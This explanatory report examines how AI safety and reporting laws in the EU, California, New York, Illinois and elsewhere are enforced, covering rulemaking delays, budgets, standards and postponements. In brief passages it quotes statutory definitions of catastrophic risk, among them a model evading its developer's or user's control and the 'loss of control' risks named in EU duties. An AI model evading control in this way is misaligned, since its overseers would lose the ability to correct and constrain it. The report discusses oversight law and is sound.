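# How AI safety and reporting laws are enforced: rules, delays, budgets and lobbying

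## What it takes for an AI safety duty to be enforced

AI safety and reporting laws require companies that develop or use AI to assess their systems' risks, publish how they manage those risks, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea, several US states and New York City have passed such laws since 2021, most of them since 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first US state law on the most powerful models. In it, lawmakers noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into requirements the state can monitor and enforce.

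A statutory duty is an obligation that an enacted law imposes. It differs from a voluntary commitment or code of practice, which a company can abandon without breaking the law. The two often coexist. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary European code on labelling AI-generated content. Companies must meet the underlying legal duty to label whether or not they sign.

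Whether a statutory duty changes what a company does depends largely on what happens after legislators pass it. The duty has to take effect, and officials or standards bodies may have to fill in the details. Legislators have to name a regulator, and somebody has to pay for its staff. The regulator then has to find out about a breach, decide to pursue it, and obtain a penalty. If any of these steps is missing, the duty can be ineffective, however strict its wording.

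### What the Californian and European laws require

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained model that users can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. A developer is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue of more than $500 million.

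The act defines its central concept, catastrophic risk, narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

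Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents (a defined class of serious events) to the state. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers or violations. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the model's trained parameters), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any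 assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The EU's AI Act uses a different category, the general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to Help Net Security, every provider of such a model must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act's duties therefore apply to many companies that SB 53 does not cover and, unlike those in SB 53, extend to copyright.

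### From enactment to a sanction

An AI safety law's requirements can take effect long after it is signed. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law does not require large developers to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit until 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months later.

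Once a law has taken effect, companies still need to know how to comply. SB 53 leaves agencies few details to decide because each large developer writes its own framework. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly had to set up channels for incident reports and risk summaries. Officials have more to decide under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts in a form that a new state office must first prescribe. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the same office has rulemaking authority, which lets it turn the statute's general terms into binding detail. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also rely on technical standards, and the EU has moved the rules' start dates to December 2027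 and August 2028.

The choice of regulator affects whether evidence reaches the body that can act on it. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office can request documents from model providers, evaluate their models, demand corrections and issue fines. The three American states divide the work between an agency, which receives reports, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who goes to court. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, and may pass them to other parts of government but doesn't have to. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. In Illinois, developers must report an incident to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time, so the attorney general doesn't rely on the agency to forward it.

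The part of SB 53 that sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The act's safety duties bind companies without any such condition, but the act neither appropriates money for supervising those duties nor charges developers a fee. New York and Illinois charge each large frontier developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering their laws.

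Even a regulator with staff has to learn of a breach, and the company holds most of the relevant facts. California relies on developers' own reports, employees who come forward, and incident reports from the public. SB 53 itself does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand documents or enter premises.

Even when a breach is known, it is penalized only if an official chooses to act. New York's attorney general "may" bring a case but does not have to. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, so if the attorney general decides not to sue, no one can collect it. The whistleblower provisions are an exception, because employees can bring their own claims for retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

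A law's penalty may not cover everyone who owes the duty. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only against large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident by the same deadline as larger developers, but the act provides no civil penalty if it fails to report. New York's penalty clause is also limited to large frontier developers. Few developers may be in this position, given what it costs to train a frontier model, but the gap shows why the word "must" in a statute is weak evidence that a duty is enforced.

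### In force, applicable, enforceable

News reports often say that an AI law has "taken effect", which can refer to any of three moments. A law is in force once it is part of the legal system. A duty in it is applicable once companies are legally required to meet it. The duty is enforceable once a regulator has the power to investigate and punish breaches.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine those providers until 2 August 2026. During the year in between, a provider that ignored its duties was breaking the law, but the Commission's AI Office had no formal means of acting against it.

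The AI Office's first formal requests for information give some indication of how companies used that year. According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, the Office sent them on 29 August 2026. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The requests are not findings of breach, and the rate of compliance can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of providers that did comply. Still, the figure suggests that a sizeable group of companies did not act on a binding duty while no one was actively enforcing it.

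Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Developers' duties under the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general could sue over them from the same day. New York's RAISE Act has been final since March 2026, but as of December 2026 developers do not yet have any duties under it. In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

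### The main statutes

The table lists seven statutes. The EU entries cover only general-purpose models. The entries for Colorado, South Korea and New York City describe the duties and penalties as first enacted.

| Statute | Main duties | Who must comply | Regulator | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content; for the most advanced models, assess and reduce large-scale risks | Providers of general-purpose AI models | AI Office of the European Commission | Applicable 2 August 2025; enforceable 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
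| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers; framework duty only above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services (reports); Attorney General (lawsuits) | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
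| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Colorado AI Act | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Attorney General | First 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026; reportedly now January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
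| South Korea AI Basic Act | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; manage the risks of high-impact systems and very large models | AI businesses | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Obtain a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary, notify candidates | Employers and employment agencies | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforcement since July 2023 | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for each later one |

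Colorado's entry is the least settled. The law firm Akerman refers to the 2024 act as something the state "had attempted", and Tech Jacks Solutions, a much thinner source, lists Colorado's law as a disclosure duty that starts in January 2027. Both suggest a narrower law than the one legislators first passed. *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) reports that the city is rebuilding its enforcement of Local Law 144, the oldest statute in the table, after a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The audit came more than two years after enforcement nominally began.

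The three state frontier laws share most of their definitions, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in these laws and in bills pending elsewhere, that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks. The laws differ mostly in the terms that matter to an enforcer. California asks a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In California, a developer can set its own reasonable timetable for the summaries on internal use by writing to the state, but in New York the office has to agree to any departure from the three-month interval.

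### Four kinds of duty

These statutes require companies to disclose information, evaluate their systems, report incidents, and follow the framework they have published. An enforcer needs different evidence to establish a breach of each duty.

Disclosure is the easiest duty to check, at least on the surface, because anyone can see whether a document is on a company's website. This is presumably how the AI Office could identify more than 30 companies without adequate training summaries within four weeks of gaining its powers. Many of the items SB 53 requires in a basic transparency report are just as easy to check, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Checking whether a published statement is true is harder. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements but excuses those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so the attorney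 general would probably need internal records to win a case. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Akerman compares the approach to American securities law, which makes companies publish information and leaves investors to judge it.

A published summary is poor evidence of how well a company has carried out a duty to evaluate its models. To judge whether a developer properly tested, say, a model's usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, an examiner has to know which tests the developer ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and which version of the model they used. That takes technical staff and often access to the model. In the EU, the AI Office can run its own evaluation if a company's answers are insufficient.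 Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, do what it has described, and summarise the results, including how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not prescribe any test.

Unlike with disclosure, silence is normal in incident reporting, so a regulator that receives no reports cannot tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported it. It has to compare the reports it holds with what it learns from employees, victims, journalists or other authorities. The wording of the deadline also affects how easily an enforcer can prove that a report was late, because the enforcer must establish what people in the company knew on a particular day. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has,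 which makes it harder for a company to argue that it was still deciding whether there had been an incident. In both states, developers have only 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The duty to follow one's own framework is the most unusual of the four, since the company writes the standard and the state enforces it. A developer that promises to withhold a model above a certain capability threshold until particular safeguards are in place, then releases it without them, faces the same civil penalty as one that fails to publish. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report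 on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give a related reason: the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims.

A careful lawyer can draft a safety framework that is almost impossible to breach. A promise such as "We will apply appropriate safeguards" gives an enforcer very little to measure conduct against. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. A company can also revise a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

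Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework means comparing the framework with what the developer did, and much of the evidence is only in internal records. Illinois has assigned this task to independent auditors from 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes their job as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore pass a developer that followed a weak framework and fault another that fell slightly short of a demanding one.

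## Waiting for rules and technical standards

Legislators can write a duty in enough detail for companies to follow it from the text alone, or they can leave essential details to an agency. California wrote most of SB 53 the first way. The law sets its own thresholds, definitions and deadlines, so developers had to comply as soon as its duties took effect, without waiting for further rules.

Congress delegated far more in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare to report serious cyberattacks to the federal government. It left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies must report and which incidents count. The reporting duties don't take effect until CISA's final rule does, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New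 Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). More than four years after Congress passed the statute, no company has had to report an attack under it.

A broadly worded law can also bind companies without a rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used it to cite a major retailer after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death. A regulator can enforce a general duty at once, but has to argue in each case about matters that a detailed rule would have settled in advance.

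### How a US agency makes a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, and then publishes a final rule. Lawyers call this "notice and comment". Later statutes and presidential orders have added steps, most of them since 1980. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the process works at OSHA.

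OSHA does much of the work on a standard before proposing it. It announces that it is considering a standard, meets employers and workers' groups, and assesses the risk. It must also show that the standard is technologically and economically feasible, and courts have required it to do so industry by industry. Its staff collect the evidence by visiting worksites, usually only where the employer agrees. If they need an industry-wide survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. When a standard would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must convene a panel of their representatives, which adds several months.

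The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them. After OSHA publishes the proposal, it takes written comments and generally holds public hearings, where an administrative law judge may allow cross-examination. Staff have to consider the comments and testimony, revise the text and send the final version to OIRA for another review.

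The length of White House review varies widely. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published in October 2026, the law firm Wiley noted that the budget office had cleared many final rules within a few weeks. But according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, Randy Rabinowitz of the advocacy group OMB Watch told senators that the review of an OSHA workplace rule takes from a few months to a few years. Interested parties can ask to meet with the reviewers during the review, and Wiley advised companies to do so quickly.

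After a rule is published, anyone it adversely affects can challenge it in court. For OSHA standards, the deadline is 60 days. A court can strike down a rule it finds arbitrary or contrary to law. The prospect of a lawsuit also slows the earlier stages, because the agency has to assemble a record that will hold up in court. After two court defeats over its first benzene standards, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent one.

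GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) from start to finish. On average, more than half of that time passed before OSHA published a proposal for public comment, and the remaining 39 months came after. The slowest standard, on scaffolds in construction, took from July 1977 to August 1996. The fastest, a 1989 update of permissible exposure limits, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down in full.

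OSHA officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays: the procedural requirements added since 1980, changes in the agency's priorities, and the strict standard that courts apply to its rules. The changes in priorities mean that staff spent some of the time working on something else. The average time rose from 70 months for standards completed in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

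### The cyber-incident reporting rule

CIRCIA is a closer precedent for AI incident reporting than workplace standards. Once it applies, companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), the law grew out of concern that voluntary reporting had left the government uninformed about major attacks, including those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial fuel pipeline.

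The statute became law on 15 March 2022 and gave CISA two years to publish a proposed rule and another 18 months to issue the final one, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal slightly late, in April 2024, and estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors. Many commenters objected to the rule's breadth, cost and overlap with other federal reporting duties.

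In September 2025, a month before the statutory deadline, the government moved the final rule to May 2026 in its regulatory agenda, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). CISA then scheduled public meetings for March and April 2026 to hear more from industry, but had to cancel them when funding for its parent department, Homeland Security, lapsed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reproduces the notice in which CISA warned that the lapses would probably delay the rule too. CISA held the meetings in June and set a new target of September.

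It missed that target too. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to OIRA on 1 October 2026 and the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, nearly five years after enactment. In the meantime, CISA encourages companies to report voluntarily, the arrangement Congress wanted to replace.

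Unlike OSHA, CISA has spent more time on its rule after proposing it than before, partly because Congress left so much open, including the definition of a "covered entity". Any definition would include or exclude thousands of companies, so each affected industry had a reason to contest it. SB 53 avoided that dispute, at least at the rulemaking stage, by setting numerical thresholds in the statute. This was easier because the law regulates a handful of developers rather than most of the economy.

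### Thirty years for an accident-reporting rule

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990 to investigate serious chemical accidents, and required it to issue a regulation on how companies must report accidental releases. The Board began operating in 1998 without one. The preamble to the rule it eventually issued, *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), describes the delay. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security recommended in 2004 that the Board issue the regulation, and GAO did the same in 2008. In June 2009 the Board published an advance notice that set out four possible approaches. It received 27 comments but took no further action on the regulation for almost a decade.

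Air Alliance Houston, an environmental group, and several other plaintiffs sued the Board in 2017. On 4 February 2019 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled for them and gave the Board 12 months to issue the rule. Law360's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall* (2019) reports that he called the Board's inaction "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation". The Board published a proposal on 12 December 2019, allowed 30 days for comments and issued the final rule on 21 February 2020. In response to comments, it extended the deadline for reporting an accident from four hours to eight.

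The rule places a very small burden on companies. The Board expected about 200 reports a year and estimated that each would take 15 minutes to submit, or about 50 hours a year for all of American industry. Companies that have already reported an accident to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for chemical spills, may not have to file another full report. Before the rule, the Board relied on that hotline and on news searches. It acknowledged that its database of 1,923 accidents from 2009 to mid-2019 probably missed some, and that much of its information came from first-day press reports.

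The final rule took effect in March 2020, but the Board said it did not plan to refer reporting discrepancies for enforcement during the first year, according to JD Supra, which publishes legal commentary. Companies therefore had little reason to fear a penalty until more than thirty years after Congress ordered the Board to make them report.

### Has procedure ossified rulemaking?

Many scholars of administrative law argue that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that notice and comment now takes so long, and uses so much of an agency's resources, that it obstructs the agency's work. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, defends this view in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). Each required analysis or review, and each likely lawsuit, adds to the time and resources a rule takes. If this view is right, an agency with a fixed budget will attempt fewer rules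 and leave outdated ones in place.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the volume and speed of federal regulation between 1950 and 1990 and found relatively weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study, used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules, and fairly quickly. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up, although this effect appeared to weaken or reverse as a proposal grew older.

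Other researchers had already questioned parts of the argument. In a 1992 study, Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules and found barely any association between White House review and how long a rule took, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work.

Pierce replied that nothing in the Yackees' 2012 study contradicts the thesis. He disputed their choice of rules, the periods they compared and their standard for deciding when a rule has taken too long. He would rely instead on people who know an agency's field, many of whom consider ossification a serious problem. His objection to the periods has some merit, because most of the extra requirements GAO lists date from 1980 or later and three-quarters of the years in the 2012 study came before that. But it doesn't apply to the 2010 study, which covers the years from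 1983 and reaches much the same conclusion. Expert opinion is also an awkward test here, because the Yackees set out to check whether the experts' belief in ossification was correct.

The two bodies of evidence may be compatible, because the government could issue hundreds of routine rules promptly and still need most of a decade for a disputed safety standard. A count of all federal rules includes many that nobody contests, whereas GAO selected only standards that OSHA considered significant. A federal rule on frontier AI would almost certainly be disputed, so OSHA's record is more relevant. That record may still overstate the likely delay, because OSHA has to prove feasibility across whole industries and consult small-business panels that many other agencies can skip.

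Studies that measure delay from the proposal onward also miss any delay before it. The Chemical Safety Board took ten weeks to go from proposal to final rule, which by that measure made it one of the fastest federal agencies. But the proposal came after 29 years of delay, and procedure explains little of that. Once a judge set a deadline, the Board completed every required step in about a year, which suggests it could have finished much earlier if it had made the rule a priority.

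State AI laws are subject to the states' own rulemaking procedures. Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* and found that state agencies also issue numerous rules. This is mildly encouraging for New York, whose RAISE Act leaves some details to a new state office. Most of the act's duties are specific enough to apply even if the office is slow.

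### Deadlines and lawsuits over delay

A legislature worried about delay can put a deadline in the statute. In GAO's sample, Congress or a court had set a timetable for 9 of the 58 standards. OSHA finished those in about 55 months on average, compared with roughly 100 months for the rest.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of deadlines. Congress exempted at least three of the nine standards from some of the usual procedures, such as the comment period, so those standards would have moved faster anyway. Legislators and judges may also set deadlines for the rules that already have the most political support. A deadline can achieve little by itself. Under CIRCIA, CISA met the first deadline almost exactly but missed the second by more than a year, and it still had not issued a final rule in November 2026.

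Someone who wants the rule can go to court. The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time and directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a decision of the federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies. Lawyers know the test by the plaintiff's initials, TRAC. The judges listed six considerations:

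1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. A timetable in the statute can give content to that rule.
3. Courts tolerate delay less where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider what hurrying one task would do to the agency's other priorities.
5. It should weigh the interests that the delay harms.
6. It need not find that the agency acted improperly.

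The case shows how reluctant judges are to intervene. In 1979, consumer groups asked the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether the telephone company AT&T had earned excessive returns. Interested parties filed comments by the end of that year, and the Commission then did nothing for almost five years. When the groups sued, the Commission promised to resolve the matter by specified dates. The court accepted the promise without deciding whether the delay had been unlawful, but kept the case open until the Commission acted.

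A plaintiff therefore has to show more than lateness. The same court held in *In Re Monroe Communications Corporation* that it will order an agency to act only when the delay is egregious. Limited resources are a strong defence, and *Agency Delay*, a law-journal article, notes that even decades of inaction may be reasonable if an agency lacks the means to do everything Congress has assigned to it. A judge who makes an agency put one rule first delays others, and the Supreme Court has warned that judges are poorly placed to make such choices. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the present factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and propose a more structured test that would still allow for limited resources.

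The Chemical Safety Board lost partly because its case was so extreme. It had an explicit duty to issue a rule but hadn't done so after nearly three decades, even though the subject concerned public health and two government watchdogs had told it to act. Few late rules will be as hard to defend, and even in this case the plaintiff waited about two years from filing to win a judgment.

Someone also needs a reason to sue over a delay. Air Alliance Houston complained that its staff had been exposed to chemical releases they lacked information about. The companies that CIRCIA will cover have no such grievance, since they avoid the cost of compliance for every month the rule is delayed. An AI reporting rule could also lack plaintiffs, because the people who would benefit from it may not know which incidents went unreported. The TRAC test applies only to federal agencies, so anyone trying to force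 New York's office to act would have to rely on state law.

### European standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems but relies on technical standards to make those duties precise. These systems include those used by employers to select job applicants and by banks to assess credit. Providers must, for example, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A harmonised standard is meant to specify what they should measure, how to test it and what to record.

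In 2023 the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are the national standards institutes of European countries. The institutes send experts, many of whom work for companies, to a joint technical committee that drafts each text. The institutes then collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final version. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the Act, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

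The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The committee could not simply adopt existing international standards, because those mostly address how an organisation manages its own risks, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It also works by consensus, which is slow when experts disagree about how to measure something like bias. The first draft, on quality management, entered its public enquiry in October 2025. That month the two bodies also decided to let drafts skip the second vote if the enquiry vote was favourable, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

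Companies must still meet their legal duties when a standard is late. They can show by other means that their systems comply, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. But without a standard, a provider has to guess what an authority will accept, and the authority has to defend its own reading of a word like "appropriate". The delay became an argument for moving the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security. If the standards arrived at the end of 2026, companies would have about a year to adopt them before December 2027.

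Finished standards can also go out of date. Congress let OSHA adopt existing industry standards without notice and comment during its first two years, and hundreds of its requirements are still based on about 200 of them. GAO found in 2012 that the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new technology. The OSHA statute did not require the agency to keep them current. An AI standard would presumably need revision much sooner, and each revision would have to go back through the committee.

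### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025 and are also written in broad terms. The Act allows a code of practice to fill the gap until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and turns the Act's general duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks into a series of steps, beginning with a written safety framework.

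Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show in another adequate way that they meet the same legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, Elon Musk's company that develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own models, did not sign.

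Meta is still bound by the Act despite its refusal, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine it on the same terms as its competitors. The Office can compare Google's conduct with specific commitments that Google accepted, but it has no agreed standard for Meta. It would have to establish what the Act itself requires, and Meta could contest that interpretation in court. The same is true of xAI on copyright and transparency.

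The Code has therefore partly served as a standard for companies willing to accept it, without taking years to draft. But a company can decline the detailed version of a duty and remain bound only by the vague one. The Commission tries to discourage this by warning in its guidelines that providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

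## Postponing duties that are already law

Legislators can change a duty's starting date after passing it into law, and a regulator or court can prevent its enforcement. In the EU, for example, an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied, and moved them back sixteen months.

### Five ways to suspend a duty

People use "delay" for several legal devices that leave companies in different positions.

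| Method | Who decides | Does the company still owe the duty? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date set by amendment | Legislature | No, until the new date | EU rules for high-risk systems |
| Grace period for fines | Legislature or regulator | Yes | EU rules for general-purpose models, August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Announced policy of not enforcing | Regulator | Yes | The Chemical Safety Board's first year of accident reporting |
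| Injunction | Court | Usually on paper, but the officials it binds cannot enforce it | Order that xAI sought against California's training-data law |
| Pre-emption | Congress, with courts settling disputes about its reach | No, as far as federal law displaces the duty | State AI moratorium proposed in 2025 |

When an amendment postpones a duty, a company that does nothing before the new date breaks no law. During a grace period, the company still has to comply. This can matter even without fines because, for instance, a customer can demand compliance in a contract, and the company can face a penalty if a breach continues after the period ends.

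A policy of not enforcing a duty has a similar effect to a delay set by law, but it is easier to reverse. The AI Office had no power to fine model providers until August 2026, whereas the Chemical Safety Board could have dropped its first-year policy of non-enforcement at any time.

South Korea's grace period has features of both. The country's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, so companies must already tell users when they are dealing with AI, but the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose any fines for at least a year. Companies know that fines could start in January 2027 at the earliest, but not when they will. The grace period probably does little to weaken deterrence for a large developer, since the maximum fine of about $20,000 is trivial beside its revenue, but it matters more to a start-up.

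A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the court decides whether the law is valid. A judge can grant one if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The injunction may protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court restricted federal judges' power to issue orders that protect people outside the case.

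Pre-emption takes the decision away from the government that passed the law. Congress can displace state law permanently or for a fixed number of years. The temporary kind is usually called a moratorium.

### The EU's AI Omnibus

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Duties for stand-alone systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts had until 2 August 2027.

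On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing both dates in an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Providers of stand-alone systems would have six months to comply after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, and providers of systems in products would have twelve. Under the draft text, set out in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, even without that confirmation.

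This arrangement would have guaranteed companies some time with the finished tools, unless the backstop came first. But they could not have known the starting date until the Commission acted, and might then have had only six months' notice. The people writing the standards, including experts employed by companies that would have to obey the law, would also have had some influence over when it began.

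In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the conditional timetable and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. Parliament took the same position later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Its final vote on the agreed text was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

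If negotiators had failed to agree before August, the duties would have started on the original date, with the standards unfinished and some countries still without a regulator. The two members who steered the bill through Parliament explained its purpose differently. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said it established legal certainty and preserved the Act's structure. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

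The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for one when a proposal would probably have major effects or there is a choice between policy options. A sixteen-month delay seems to meet at least the second condition, since the Commission could have kept some duties on schedule or suspended only the fines. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million in administrative costs.

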